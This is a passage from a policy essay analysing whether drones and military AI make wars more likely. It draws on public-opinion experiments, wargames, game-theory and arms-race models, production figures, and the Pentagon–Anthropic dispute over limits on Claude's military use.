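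Several researchers whom Walsh and Schulzke discuss think that politicians and generals overestimate the public's fear of casualties. If so, weapons that spare soldiers could remove a restraint that came mainly from leaders' own misjudgment. The effect on decisions would be just as real, but opinion polls would not detect it.

Russia has kept fighting in Ukraine despite enormous losses. A government that controls the news and faces no serious election can survive losses that might bring down an elected one. But expected deaths may still have influenced Russia's decision to invade, because leaders act on the losses they expect, and Russia's leaders probably expected a short war in 2022. Once soldiers have died, stopping the war means admitting that their deaths achieved nothing. Walsh and Schulzke cite evidence that this reasoning helped sustain American support for the war in Iraq.

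If its own soldiers' deaths do little to restrain a government, replacing soldiers with machines removes little restraint, although the machines may help when the government runs short of soldiers. The argument should therefore apply most strongly to democracies. It also requires that voters know about the war. Simmons-Edler and colleagues point out that fewer people on the battlefield means fewer witnesses, so a government could more easily hide both a campaign and its crimes.

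A reputation for avoiding casualties can invite attack. Osama bin Laden claimed that the withdrawal from Somalia proved the United States would not accept the losses of war. During a confrontation over Taiwan in 1996, a Chinese official told the Americans that they lacked the will to fight. If a country can fight without losing many soldiers, its threats become more believable, and some rivals who would otherwise have risked a war may back down. Fewer deaths might therefore prevent some wars while making others easier to start.

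### Experiments on drones and public support

To test whether safer weapons increase public support for using force, Walsh and Schulzke gave Americans a news story about a planned attack on al-Qaeda bases in Yemen. Each reader saw a randomly assigned version in which the United States would use drones, crewed aircraft or paratroopers, then rated their support on a seven-point scale. One sample of 1,000 adults was representative of the US population, and another 1,202 people came from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs.

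In the representative sample, the odds that a reader would give the strongest support were 28 percent lower for paratroopers than for drones, after adjusting for traits such as age and party. For example, if 40 percent of those who read about drones chose "definitely carry out attack", about 32 percent of those who read about paratroopers would do so. In the online sample, the odds were 35 to 37 percent lower. Readers expected more American casualties with paratroopers, but they did not expect the attack to be less successful or to kill more civilians, which suggests that concern for soldiers explains the difference.

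However, drones had no reliable advantage over crewed aircraft. Americans had watched their air force fight for decades with very few losses, and they seem to regard any air attack as fairly safe. Walsh and Schulzke conclude that drones make only a modest difference, and that the gap in strength between the two sides does more to remove the fear of casualties.

Even that modest difference may be overstated. People who read that leaders have chosen drones may guess that the mission would be unusually dangerous for soldiers, and may react to that guess as well as to the weapon. In three further experiments, reported in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, McDonald and Walsh (2020) led readers to believe that the weather had determined the choice. Support for drones and for ground troops then no longer differed. Walsh worked on both studies, so he was correcting his own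 earlier result, and the 28 percent is better read as an upper estimate.

Evidence from other studies is mixed. In *Prone to Drone*, a Purdue University dissertation, Shelby found that people considered drones less risky than ground forces and supported force more when drones were available. In an experiment with 1,248 Americans, published in The American Prospect, danger to troops reduced support for a strike, but danger to civilians reduced it more. If that holds generally, a weapon that shifts danger from soldiers to civilians could lose more support than it gains, provided the public hears about the danger to civilians.

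*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of the dangers of AI, cites studies as suggesting that countries are "more willing to initiate conflicts" when autonomous systems can replace troops. The experiments described here cannot support such a broad claim. Their participants were individual Americans answering questions about remotely flown drones. Governments do not always follow public opinion, and people might feel differently about a weapon that selects its own targets.

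### The drone campaign in Pakistan

Governments' use of drones is more direct evidence. The United States was not officially at war in Pakistan, but it carried out four drone strikes there in 2007, 34 in 2008, 53 in 2009 and 119 in 2010, according to Walsh and Schulzke. It is hard to imagine an American president sending commandos or crewed bombers into Pakistan more than a hundred times in a year, so drones probably made a campaign of that size possible.

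But the aircraft had carried missiles since 2001, so the arrival of armed aircraft does not explain the steep rise in strikes in 2008. Early that year the United States, which had required operators to locate a particular militant leader, began letting them attack groups of armed men who behaved like militants. Strikes fell to 73 in 2011 and 48 in 2012, as officials tightened the rules to protect civilians. Throughout these years American pilots faced no danger over Pakistan, yet the number of strikes varied thirtyfold.

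UNIDIR (2023), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, notes that armed drones may lower the political threshold for using force by creating an impression of lower risk. The US drone campaign in Pakistan fits that description. But it consisted of small strikes against groups that could not shoot back at the pilots, so it is weak evidence about wars between states.

### When the enemy shoots down a machine

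Simmons-Edler and colleagues fear that clashes between equals will escalate, but a state may have less reason to retaliate when it loses a machine than when it loses a crew. In 1995 a Bosnian Serb missile shot down the American pilot Scott O'Grady, and his six days in hiding and his rescue became a major news story. Two months later a Predator drone crashed in Bosnia after coming under enemy fire, and the loss drew little attention.

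Lin-Greenberg (2022) gives a closer comparison in *Wargame of Drones*. Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October 2015, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. The two incidents also differ in other ways, so Lin-Greenberg used wargames to test the effect of having a crew while keeping everything else the same.

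He divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams. Each team had 30 minutes to plan an American response after the fictional state of Katunia shot down a reconnaissance aircraft over a neighbouring US ally. Four teams read that the aircraft was an unarmed Predator. The other three read that it was a similar plane with a crew of four, all of whom had died.

All three teams that lost a crew recommended a military strike, and none of the four that lost a drone did. The drone teams proposed diplomatic protests, fighter escorts or a show of force. One agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator." Two of the three teams that lost a crew also wanted to send forces into Katunia to recover the bodies, which would have risked more deaths and a wider conflict. If the type of aircraft had made no difference, there would have been a 1 in 35 chance that the three strike recommendations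 all came from the teams that lost a crew.

Seven teams is a small sample, so Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American officers. They too favoured milder retaliation for an attack on a drone than for one on a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived and was rescued. Officers therefore seem to react to an attack on people even when nobody dies.

In another wargame, Lin-Greenberg found that players were also readier to shoot down a rival's aircraft if it had no crew. States also send drones where they would not risk a pilot. MIT SHASS's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* quotes him describing drone incidents as "new rungs on the escalation ladder", meaning new ways for states to confront each other without attacking people.

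Whether drones make war more or less likely depends on how many incidents occur and how often they escalate. If one in 20 incidents involving crewed aircraft led to war, and one in 100 involving drones did, drones would raise the risk of war only if they caused more than five times as many incidents. Nobody has measured either escalation rate. Lin-Greenberg also expects a state that keeps losing drones to eventually respond more forcefully.

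The players were Americans planning for a commander, and elected leaders might feel more pressure to respond than they did. Military Times' *Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world into more conflicts?* (2019) raises the question of whether Chinese or Russian officers would react the same way. It also reports that, given a choice between a crewed bomber and a similar one without a crew, some participants chose the crewed bomber because it showed "skin in the game", and many teams asked for both. A leader may therefore put people at risk on purpose to convince a rival, even when a machine could do the job.

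### What the war with Iran can show

In 2019 Iran shot down an American naval drone worth $130 million. President Trump said there was "nobody in the drone" and that a crew would have made a big difference. The United States responded with a cyberattack. In 2026 Trump went to war with Iran. The United States could have bombed Iran at fairly low risk to its own forces in 2019 too, so low expected losses were not enough to cause a war.

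They may still have been necessary. The United States did not invade, and as in Kosovo it chose the method that put the fewest of its own people at risk. But the war is not evidence that AI made the decision easier, because American forces could already bomb with little risk to themselves without Maven.

To learn whether expected casualties mattered, historians would need the estimates Trump received before the war and the options he rejected. If advisers had predicted hundreds of American deaths and he had still been ready to go ahead, the argument would fail in this case. If he had rejected a plan because of its expected losses and then accepted one that relied on Maven to reduce them, AI would be part of the cause. Without such records, the war is consistent with both accounts.

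It does illustrate a different danger in Fearon's model, which is that leaders can correctly estimate the cost of fighting but misjudge what it will achieve. The air strikes did not end the war, and Iran kept attacking US forces stationed in the region. Taking crews out of aircraft would not have protected those forces, because their bases were already within Iran's reach.

AI could lower the threshold for war more by replacing ground troops than by replacing pilots. Crewed aircraft are already safe enough that Americans in Walsh and Schulzke's experiment accepted strikes by them as readily as strikes by drones. An invasion still requires infantry, and the risk to their lives restrains leaders. Robots that could seize and hold a city would remove that restraint, but today's ground robots are far from able to do this.

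### Attacks away from the battlefield

Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that countries without autonomous weapons may turn to terrorism, assassination and attacks on civilians, because they have no other way to deter or punish a country that sends machines instead of soldiers. In Fearon's terms, the weaker side would be trying to raise the attacker's cost of war again.

Weak groups that face machines may plausibly be more likely to attack civilians far away, but there is little evidence that they are. Al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies in 1998 and the warship USS *Cole* in 2000, before the United States had used an armed drone. Weak groups attacked civilians long before then, often because they could not defeat an army. Groups based in Yemen tried to bring down airliners bound for the United States in 2010 and 2011, during the drone campaign, but they might have done so anyway. To isolate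 the effect of machines, researchers would have to compare equally weak groups, some facing soldiers and others facing machines, and see which were more likely to attack distant civilians.

Opponents can also attack military targets, such as the drone crews that Russia's Rubicon unit hunts in Ukraine. Remote warfare can put such targets in a country's own territory. When the United States first tried to kill someone with a Predator, in October 2001, the pilots flew the aircraft over Afghanistan from a mobile station in the car park of the CIA's headquarters in Virginia. An enemy who attacked them there would have been attacking people taking part in the war, but in a place surrounded by civilians.

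The third step of the argument is weaker if leaders foresee such retaliation. If machines cut the cost of war from 0.2 to 0.05 but expected attacks at home add 0.1, the cost is 0.15 and war is worth 0.45 to A. A then prefers to keep its half, as it did before the machines, though the danger that soldiers used to bear now falls on civilians. Machines would therefore both make war more likely and bring on terrorism mainly where leaders did not foresee the terrorism or did not expect voters to blame them for it.

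Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose that states use autonomous weapons only alongside a meaningful human presence on the battlefield, which would keep some of the risk to their own soldiers that the researchers believe restrains leaders. The philosopher Bradley Strawser holds the opposite view, that armed forces have a moral duty to protect their members as far as they can. Under the proposed rule, a commander might have to endanger soldiers whom a machine could have replaced, and then explain to their families that the risk was meant to discourage future wars. The rule would also need a strict definition of presence, because a government could otherwise comply by sending a few crewed aircraft that the enemy cannot shoot down, which would restore hardly any of the restraint.

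## Why states race to field these weapons

Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose that governments keep soldiers on the battlefield to restrain themselves, but a government that did so could not count on its rivals to do the same. It would lose soldiers soon, while any benefit would come later and depend on what other governments did.

Commanders also expect these weapons to be used against their own troops. *Joint Chiefs chairman says U.S. forces must prepare to be ‘hunted’* (Harper, 2026) reports a September speech by General Dan Caine, the top American officer. Caine said that in parts of the Ukrainian front a new Russian recruit survives as little as 20 to 30 minutes, though he gave no source. He also described how an uncrewed boat helped rescue two American helicopter pilots from the sea near Oman in June. Examples like these make it hard to argue for restraint, because the wars that restraint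 might prevent are hypothetical.

### Adoption as a game

Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show why two states might both adopt a weapon even though each would prefer that neither had it. The table uses Lanchester's equations to give an example. It assumes that the new weapons kill four times as fast as the old ones and that soldiers still fill half of the exposed positions. It lists each side's casualties per day at the start of a war, as a multiple of the rate when neither side has the new weapons.

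| | B refrains | B adopts |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | A 1, B 1 | A 4, B 0.5 |
| **A adopts** | A 0.5, B 4 | A 2, B 2 |

If B refrains, A cuts its losses from 1 to 0.5 by adopting the weapons. If B adopts them, A cuts its losses from 4 to 2 by doing the same. A therefore adopts them no matter what it expects B to do, and B reasons the same way. Each side ends up with losses of 2, but would have had losses of 1 if neither had adopted the weapons. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to refrain does not solve it, because each side gains by breaking the promise.

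Adoption also has drawbacks that the table leaves out. The weapons cost money, may hit friendly troops or civilians, and may start a clash that nobody ordered. Suppose leaders consider these drawbacks together as bad as an extra loss of 0.8.

| | B refrains | B adopts |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | A 1, B 1 | A 4, B 1.3 |
| **A adopts** | A 1.3, B 4 | A 2.8, B 2.8 |

A now does best by matching B. If B refrains, A loses 1 by refraining and 1.3 by adopting, but if B adopts, A loses 4 by refraining and 2.8 by adopting. Theorists call this an assurance game, because both sides will hold back if each is sure enough that the other will. A has to be more than 80 percent sure that B will refrain before refraining is the better choice. At 70 percent, A's expected loss is 1.9 if it refrains and 1.75 if it adopts, so A adopts out of caution, even if B never meant to adopt.

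The size of the extra costs determines which game the two states are playing. With these killing rates, costs below 0.5 produce a prisoner's dilemma, and costs between 0.5 and 2 produce an assurance game. Above 2, a state would refrain even if its rival adopted. The game also depends on the share of people still in danger. If machines fill four in five posts and there are no extra costs, each side loses 0.8 when both adopt and 1 when neither does. Adoption by both then saves soldiers on each side, so there is no dilemma, at least in terms of their own casualties.

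In an assurance game, each side's choice depends partly on what it can see of the other's. States can count ships and missile silos by satellite, but they cannot see whether a drone's software waits for an operator's approval, and a change of orders could remove that step. The standard of being 80 percent sure of a rival's restraint is therefore hard to meet, and proposals for international limits have to account for that.

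Ukraine knows that Russia has adopted, so only the right-hand column matters, and in both tables Ukraine loses fewer people by adopting. The United States and China are at peace and could in principle still both refrain (the top left corner). The tables probably understate their temptation to adopt, too, because the tables include only casualties, and a state that refrains alone may also lose the war.

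### Richardson's equations

The games describe a single choice, whereas states add to their arsenals year after year. Lewis Fry Richardson, an English physicist who drove ambulances in the First World War, described that process with a pair of equations:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = kx − ay + g

Here x and y are the two states' levels of arms, and dx/dt is the rate at which the first state's level changes. The constant k measures how strongly each state reacts to the other's arms, and a measures how much the burden of existing arms slows a state's buildup. The term g stands for grievances or ambitions that would lead a state to arm even without a rival.

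The build-up stops when x and y both equal g/(a − k), because both rates of change are then zero. Suppose a is 0.5 and g is 1 for both states. If neither reacted to the other, each would settle at 2. With k at 0.3 they settle at 5, and with k at 0.45 they settle at 20, so increasing k by half quadruples the arsenals. At 0.5 the arsenals never settle, and above 0.5 their growth accelerates. The next table shows the build-up, with time in years, for two states that start with no arms of this kind.

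| Reaction to the rival (k) | Arms after 5 years | After 20 years | Eventual level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.2 | 4.9 | 5 |
| 0.45 | 4.4 | 12.6 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 20.0 | none, steady growth |
| 0.55 | 5.7 | 34.4 | none, accelerating growth |

In the model, a race that will level off (4.4) looks much like one that will keep growing (5.7) after five years. AI-guided drones have been in wide use for less than five years, so no one can tell from today's production figures which kind of race is under way, if the model applies at all.

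Secrecy can make the race worse. If k is 0.3 but each state overestimates the other's arms by half, each behaves as though k were 0.45, and both settle at an arms level of 20 instead of 5. Software is easy to hide and exaggerate, so errors of that size are plausible. But a runaway race can be prevented if just one state reacts weakly. If A's reaction is 0.8 and B's is only 0.2, the two settle at about 14.4 and 7.8, because arms grow without limit only when the product of the two reactions exceeds the product of the two restraints.

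Richardson found that his equations closely fit the military budgets of Europe's rival alliances before 1914, but he had only a handful of yearly figures. The model also leaves out much that matters for AI. Its states react mechanically, without looking ahead or negotiating, and can build whatever they decide to build. It measures arms with one number, although a cheap software update can improve thousands of existing drones. That number doesn't distinguish jammers from attack drones, so the model ignores whether weapons favour attack or defence.

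### What the states are building

Ukraine has the largest documented build-up, though the figures come from its government. Manufacturers there made about 2.2 million drones in 2024. Struck-Feshchenko (2026), in *Zelensky Says Ukraine Plans to Double Drone Production to 20M Per Year*, reports President Zelenskyy's claim in July that output had reached 10 million a year, which would be about 27,000 a day. Steckler (2026), in the Carnegie Endowment study *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, puts Ukraine's use at roughly 9,000 a day. Stockpiling, training and growth since that count may explain part of the gap, but Zelenskyy may also have been describing what factories could make with enough money.

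In October Ukraine's defence ministry said that its drone orders so far in 2026 were 5.5 times those of a year earlier, and that deliveries were almost 3.7 times as high (Powers, 2026). The article's headline, *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*, mistakes deliveries to the ministry's procurement agency for production, and gives the increase as 370 percent when it was almost 270 percent. Orders normally grow faster than deliveries in a build-up, so counting orders would overstate what soldiers had received.

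The United States has far more money but fewer drones. Congress appropriated a record of about $1 trillion for defence in 2026, and President Trump has requested $1.5 trillion for 2027. In 2023, the Biden administration launched the Replicator Initiative to field thousands of cheap uncrewed systems within two years. According to Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, it had delivered hundreds by the August 2025 deadline, and most were Switchblades, which cost roughly $100,000 each. Most of Ukraine's expendable drones cost less than $1,000.

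Replicator had no budget of its own, so it depended on the armed services, which insisted on their existing contracts. A committee of the services chose the aircraft. Separate offices then managed the Switchblade's airframe and warhead. Steckler also blames weak industry. Ukrainian workers at one electronics manufacturer earn about $500 a month on average, around a tenth of the pay for comparable work in the United States. American rules also restrict the cheap Chinese parts that Ukraine and Russia both use.

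On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together the buyers and users of these weapons. Vincent (2026) reports in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* that the command still needs legislation and that the Pentagon hopes to establish it by October 2027. Until then, a small team called Project Agincourt will try out a system in which soldiers, engineers and companies revise equipment together.

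| Programme | Official promise or target | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Replicator (US) | Thousands of systems in 18–24 months | Hundreds by the deadline |
| SkyFoundry (US Army) | Millions of drones in 2–3 years | Recently launched |
| LUCAS attack drone (US) | $30 million contract in summer 2025 | In combat less than a year later |
| Autonomous Warfare Command (US) | Established by October 2027 | Announced, awaiting legislation |
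| All drones (Ukraine) | 20 million a year | 10 million a year, by Zelenskyy's account |
| Long-range drones (Ukraine) | 1,000 a day | About 300 a day |

The last row comes from Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026). Three hundred drones a day is already about 110,000 a year. Almost none of these figures, American or Ukrainian, separates drones with AI guidance from drones without it.

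China's strength is easier to see in its industry than in its military. According to Steckler, Chinese drones make up 90 percent of the American commercial market and more than 80 percent of the world's. China also dominates the supply of batteries and rare earths, and is on course to control the market for the simpler chips that drones use in large numbers. Even drones on the Pentagon's approved list often contain Chinese motors, batteries or controllers. In a war with China, the United States could lose access to these parts. China displayed uncrewed aircraft and undersea drones at a parade in Beijing in September 2025, but the parade did not show how many it has or how well their software works.

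Russia and Ukraine each make millions of uncrewed systems a year. Most are piloted first-person-view (FPV) drones, though Russia's V2U drone reportedly needs no operator. Investigators have found Nvidia's Jetson processors, small computers that can run AI on board, in both countries' drones. Russia gets the processors through grey-market suppliers, so export controls have made autonomy more expensive for Russia but haven't prevented it.

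### Whether "arms race" is the right name

Paul Scharre thinks "arms race" is the wrong term for what he describes as a competition to adopt a general-purpose technology. He points out that AI accounts for only about 1 percent of the US defence budget. States in a classic arms race, such as Britain and Germany building battleships before 1914, spent a large part of their military budgets on the weapons they were racing to build.

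Steckler's study gives a further reason for doubt. It identifies eight barriers to adoption in the American armed forces:

1. the technology's own limits,
2. resistance to change,
3. bureaucracy,
4. politics,
5. weak industry,
6. the need for testing,
7. the difficulty of fitting new machines into existing units,
8. and human approval of the use of force.

Steckler notes that the US Army took twelve years to replace its fitness test, and that changing how it fights will be harder. He draws on Michael Horowitz's theory that adoption depends on an organisation's capacity to change as well as its money. An army that buys autonomous drones but keeps its old units, training and promotions may get little from them.

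Others do talk of a race. The White House wants the armed forces to "aggressively adopt" AI to preserve American military superiority, and Hegseth wants an "AI-first" force. Eric Schmidt compares AI's effect on war to that of nuclear weapons. Palmer Luckey, who founded Anduril, argues that an arsenal of AI weapons could prevent a third world war. Both men's companies sell such weapons, so their views deserve somewhat less weight.

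Ukraine and Russia are in an arms race, if that means each side's effort responds to the other's. Each has answered the other's jammers, fibre-optic drones and interceptors within months. American motives are mixed. The Biden administration presented Replicator as an answer to China's advantage in numbers, but Hegseth justified the new command mainly by what Ukraine had learned about adapting quickly. An army might copy methods from a foreign war even if China stopped buying drones. In Richardson's model, that part of the build-up belongs to g, which covers motives independent of a rival's arms, rather than k, which measures the response to those arms.

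Scharre's 1 percent figure is good evidence that AI is not yet straining budgets, but weaker evidence that AI does not matter. Steckler puts the price of a guidance module from The Fourth Law at $300, well above the $70 reported elsewhere. Even at $300, fitting one to each of 10 million drones would cost $3 billion, or 0.3 percent of American defence spending. A technology this cheap could change a war without taking up much of a budget. The share of new weapons that carry AI would be a better measure of its importance, but no government publishes it.

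The barriers Steckler describes are likewise evidence that adoption is slow, but they don't rule out a race. Slow adoption can even increase the pressure to start, because a government that needs ten years to adopt a weapon cannot wait to see whether its rival does so first. Steckler expects a war with China to remove many of the barriers, but warns that there might then be no time to build factories and retrain units. To learn whether the United States and China are reacting to each other, researchers would need both countries' orders for these weapons by year and what each country believed about the other when it placed them.

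### Copies and countermeasures

An advantage in drones seldom lasts, because rivals can copy the machine or find a way to defeat it. The LUCAS drone, which the United States used against Iran in 2026, was reverse-engineered from Iran's own Shahed. SpektreWorks, which makes the LUCAS, may have as few as fifteen employees.

Fibre-optic drones, which use a cable to resist jamming, spread in a similar way. Russia gained an early lead because some senior Ukrainians thought the idea too primitive, until demands from the front overcame their doubts. A Ukrainian fibre-optic drone, the Shrike 10 Fiber, has since won the first round of the Pentagon's Drone Dominance competition, which has more than $1 billion in contracts at stake. It scored 99.3 points out of 100, more than ten points ahead of the next entry.

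Scharre (2026) argues that the spread of drones and AI is ending the technological dominance that American forces relied on. In earlier decades, the United States had long leads in stealth and precision-guided weapons. Now small states and armed groups can buy or build precise weapons too. He calls the war with Iran the first taste of this era.

Adopting AI gives an army new weaknesses as well as new abilities, and some countermeasures are simple. US Marines once fooled an AI surveillance camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and by pretending to be trees. Russian and Ukrainian troops use plywood decoys, smoke and cloaks that mask body heat. China is reportedly training soldiers in "counter-AI warfare", which includes corrupting an enemy's data and exploiting weaknesses in its algorithms.

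Fast copying weakens the incentive to adopt first, if leaders foresee it. Suppose that in the first table A adopts alone and B copies it after twelve weeks of a year-long war. Russia and Ukraine have often adapted to each other's jamming at least that quickly. A's losses are 0.5 for twelve weeks and 2 for the other forty, an average of about 1.65, compared with 1 if neither side had adopted. Adopting first therefore makes the year worse for A's own soldiers unless the lead lasts at least about 35 weeks. Waiting is also less dangerous than the table suggests, since B's losses average about 2.5 instead of 4.

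This calculation assumes a long war. A government that expects to win or fears losing within twelve weeks will still want the lead. The calculation also assumes that the side that is behind can copy everything that matters, but armies copy machines much faster than they learn to use them. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025 and has over thirty drone schools. Soldiers there say an FPV pilot needs about three months to become even minimally effective.

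Learning to use drones well can take much longer than copying them. An American company copied an Iranian drone in about a year, but the US Army spent nearly two decades failing to build on its own early success in pairing drones with Apache helicopters. In Iraq in 2006, the pairing raised the success rate of missions from 80 percent to as much as 95 percent, according to the commander of the brigade that used it. From 2014 the Army tried to repeat this with the Shadow, an ageing drone that was slow to launch and could not fly in weather that Apaches could handle. Some units left their Shadows behind when they deployed. The Army nevertheless honoured Steckler's squadron partly for its commitment to the idea. It kept the programme until 2025 and went on praising it after deciding to end it.

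### Testing in a hurry

Competition pushes states to cut testing, which takes time and delivers no weapons. In May 2025 the Pentagon cut the staff of its main weapons-testing office by nearly 74 percent and its budget by 80 percent. Two former directors warned that troops could receive "shiny new tools that fail when it matters most". According to a RAND estimate that Steckler cites, testing accounts for 21 percent of development costs for fixed-wing aircraft and 15 percent for guided weapons, so eliminating it would save at most about a fifth of those costs.

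Fielding a weapon quickly can save lives when the alternative is to have no weapon. Ukraine used to take one to two years to approve an uncrewed system and can now do so in as little as two weeks. A soldier told Steckler that his side did not worry about failures, because "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it." This works for a drone that costs a few hundred dollars, has a pilot and usually harms nobody when it fails. But a weapon that selects its own targets may fail by attacking the wrong people, and its owners may learn of the mistake only after launching many more.

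Earlier American weapons show that both haste and delay can cause problems. The Switchblade reached Ukraine after limited testing and performed poorly under Russian jamming. In Vietnam, marines received a rapidly introduced rifle, the M16, that often failed. But long testing does not guarantee a useful weapon. The Navy's Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, first flew about a year after its 2012 contract but was not ready for operations until 2019, and the Navy decided to give it up in 2024.

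Poor testing can also slow adoption. In 2024, during fighting with the Houthis, the captain of an American warship delayed an AI software update because of doubts about using it in combat. Soldiers who distrust a machine don't use it, as happened with Apache crews and the Shadow.

The same pressure affects general AI models. War on the Rocks reports that on 1 May 2026 the Pentagon increased the number of advanced AI suppliers for its most highly classified networks from one to eight, without adding evaluators or lawyers to match. Anthropic had been the only supplier before then. If the evaluation staff stayed the same size and split its time equally, each supplier would get an eighth of the attention the first had received. A presidential memorandum of 5 June then called for the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment".

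### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency has said that computer vision raised the number of targets staff could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Anthropic's model Claude to the Maven system raised it to 5,000. These figures count targets processed, and American forces struck far fewer a day in Iran, but the increase helps explain why the Pentagon wanted no restrictions on the model.

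Anthropic's terms barred, among other uses, mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave it three days to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or invoke a law that could compel it to provide Claude without limits. The supply-chain label is meant for suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage military systems.

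The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused two days later. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he wrote that autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but objected that current AI models were too unreliable to run them and would endanger American troops as well as civilians. He said that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making the systems more reliable, and that the Pentagon had not accepted.

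Hegseth also appealed to soldiers' safety. When he announced the designation on 27 February, he accused Anthropic of putting "Silicon Valley ideology above American lives" and of seeking a veto over military operations. Anthropic claimed to be protecting American troops from an unreliable weapon, while Hegseth claimed that going without a useful one would endanger them. Neither published evidence of how many soldiers such a weapon would save or endanger.

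The Pentagon's stronger argument is that elected leaders and the officials they appoint should decide how the country fights, because they answer to voters and a company does not. AFPI, a policy institute that supported the government in court, argues that a supplier cannot embed itself in military systems and keep a private veto over lawful operations. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had proposed that officers call the company in real time to request exceptions. A commander in battle would hardly have time to wait for a reply.

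Michael also warned in a memorandum that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. But the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records as undisputed that Anthropic cannot change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and cannot see what officers ask it. The limits existed only in the contract. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth formally signed the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei about a new draft of the contract: "we are very close here".

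The Pentagon and Anthropic may have been closer on autonomous weapons than their statements suggested. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, a Pentagon spokesman said in February that the department did not want to use AI to develop weapons that operate without human involvement. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) noted in April that no advanced general-purpose AI model was publicly known to be running such weapons. But the spokesman's statement does not bind the Pentagon, which may change its mind as models improve. The department wanted to make that decision without Anthropic, which wanted a say in it.

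The courts have disagreed. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, though the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal. In September, Michael said the company was still designated a supply chain risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*.

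A separate case concerned a different law, a 2018 act on the security of government purchases. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude under that act. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for the view that keeping Claude in military systems posed a national-security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Anthropic argues that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, wrote on 20 November that the full court would probably agree to rehear it. The exclusion remains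 in force unless a court decides otherwise.

Competition also pushes AI suppliers to go along. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. A company that refuses alone loses the contract, and the Pentagon can still build the weapon with a competitor's model. OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed agreements without the limits Anthropic had demanded, and both then faced criticism and resignations. If all the leading companies had insisted on the same limits, the Pentagon would have had to accept them, use weaker models or try to compel a supplier. It has eight companies on its classified networks, so it has less need to compromise with any one of them.

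## Effects on crises and on nuclear deterrence

An arms race becomes most dangerous in a crisis, when each government must choose between waiting and attacking. In Fearon's basic model, a state's chance of winning is the same whoever starts the war. But if the chance depends on who strikes first, a government that would rather keep the peace may attack because it fears its rival is about to.

### When fear makes striking first pay

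Suppose again that state A holds half of a territory worth 1, so that peace is worth 0.5 to it, and that war would cost it 0.2. A's chance of winning the whole territory is 0.65 if it strikes first and 0.4 if state B does. Striking first is worth 0.65 − 0.2 = 0.45, which is less than peace, so A has no reason to attack if it feels safe. But a war that B starts is worth only 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 to A. If A believes that B will attack with probability q, waiting is worth:

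0.5 × (1 − q) + 0.2 × q = 0.5 − 0.3q

This falls below 0.45 when q exceeds one sixth. A would then attack even though it prefers peace to any war and thinks B will probably stay at peace.

B's chance of winning is 0.6 if it strikes first and 0.35 if A does, so with the same costs, B should attack once it thinks A is more than about 29 percent likely to attack. To estimate how likely an attack is, each side has to guess how frightened the other is. Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied nuclear strategy, called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

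If striking first gives no advantage and each side has a 0.5 chance of winning whoever moves first, striking is worth 0.3 and waiting is worth 0.5 − 0.2q. Waiting is never worth less than 0.3, so fear of being attacked does not by itself give either side a reason to attack. The table shows what happens between two equal states as the advantage of moving first grows.

| Chance of winning if a state strikes first | Chance if its rival does | Striking pays if the rival's attack is more likely than |
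|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | never pays |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 60% |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 33% |
| 0.65 | 0.35 | 14% |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0% |

Lowering the cost of war has a similar effect. If machines cut A's cost in the first example from 0.2 to 0.15, striking first is worth exactly as much to A as peace, and even the slightest fear that B will attack makes striking first the better choice.

AI could increase the advantage of striking first by finding more of the enemy's weapons in the opening hours, before the enemy can move or use them. It could also reduce that advantage, because an army that relies on thousands of cheap drones stored in cellars and garages loses less to a surprise attack than one that depends on a few air bases.

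### Whether AI favours attack or defence

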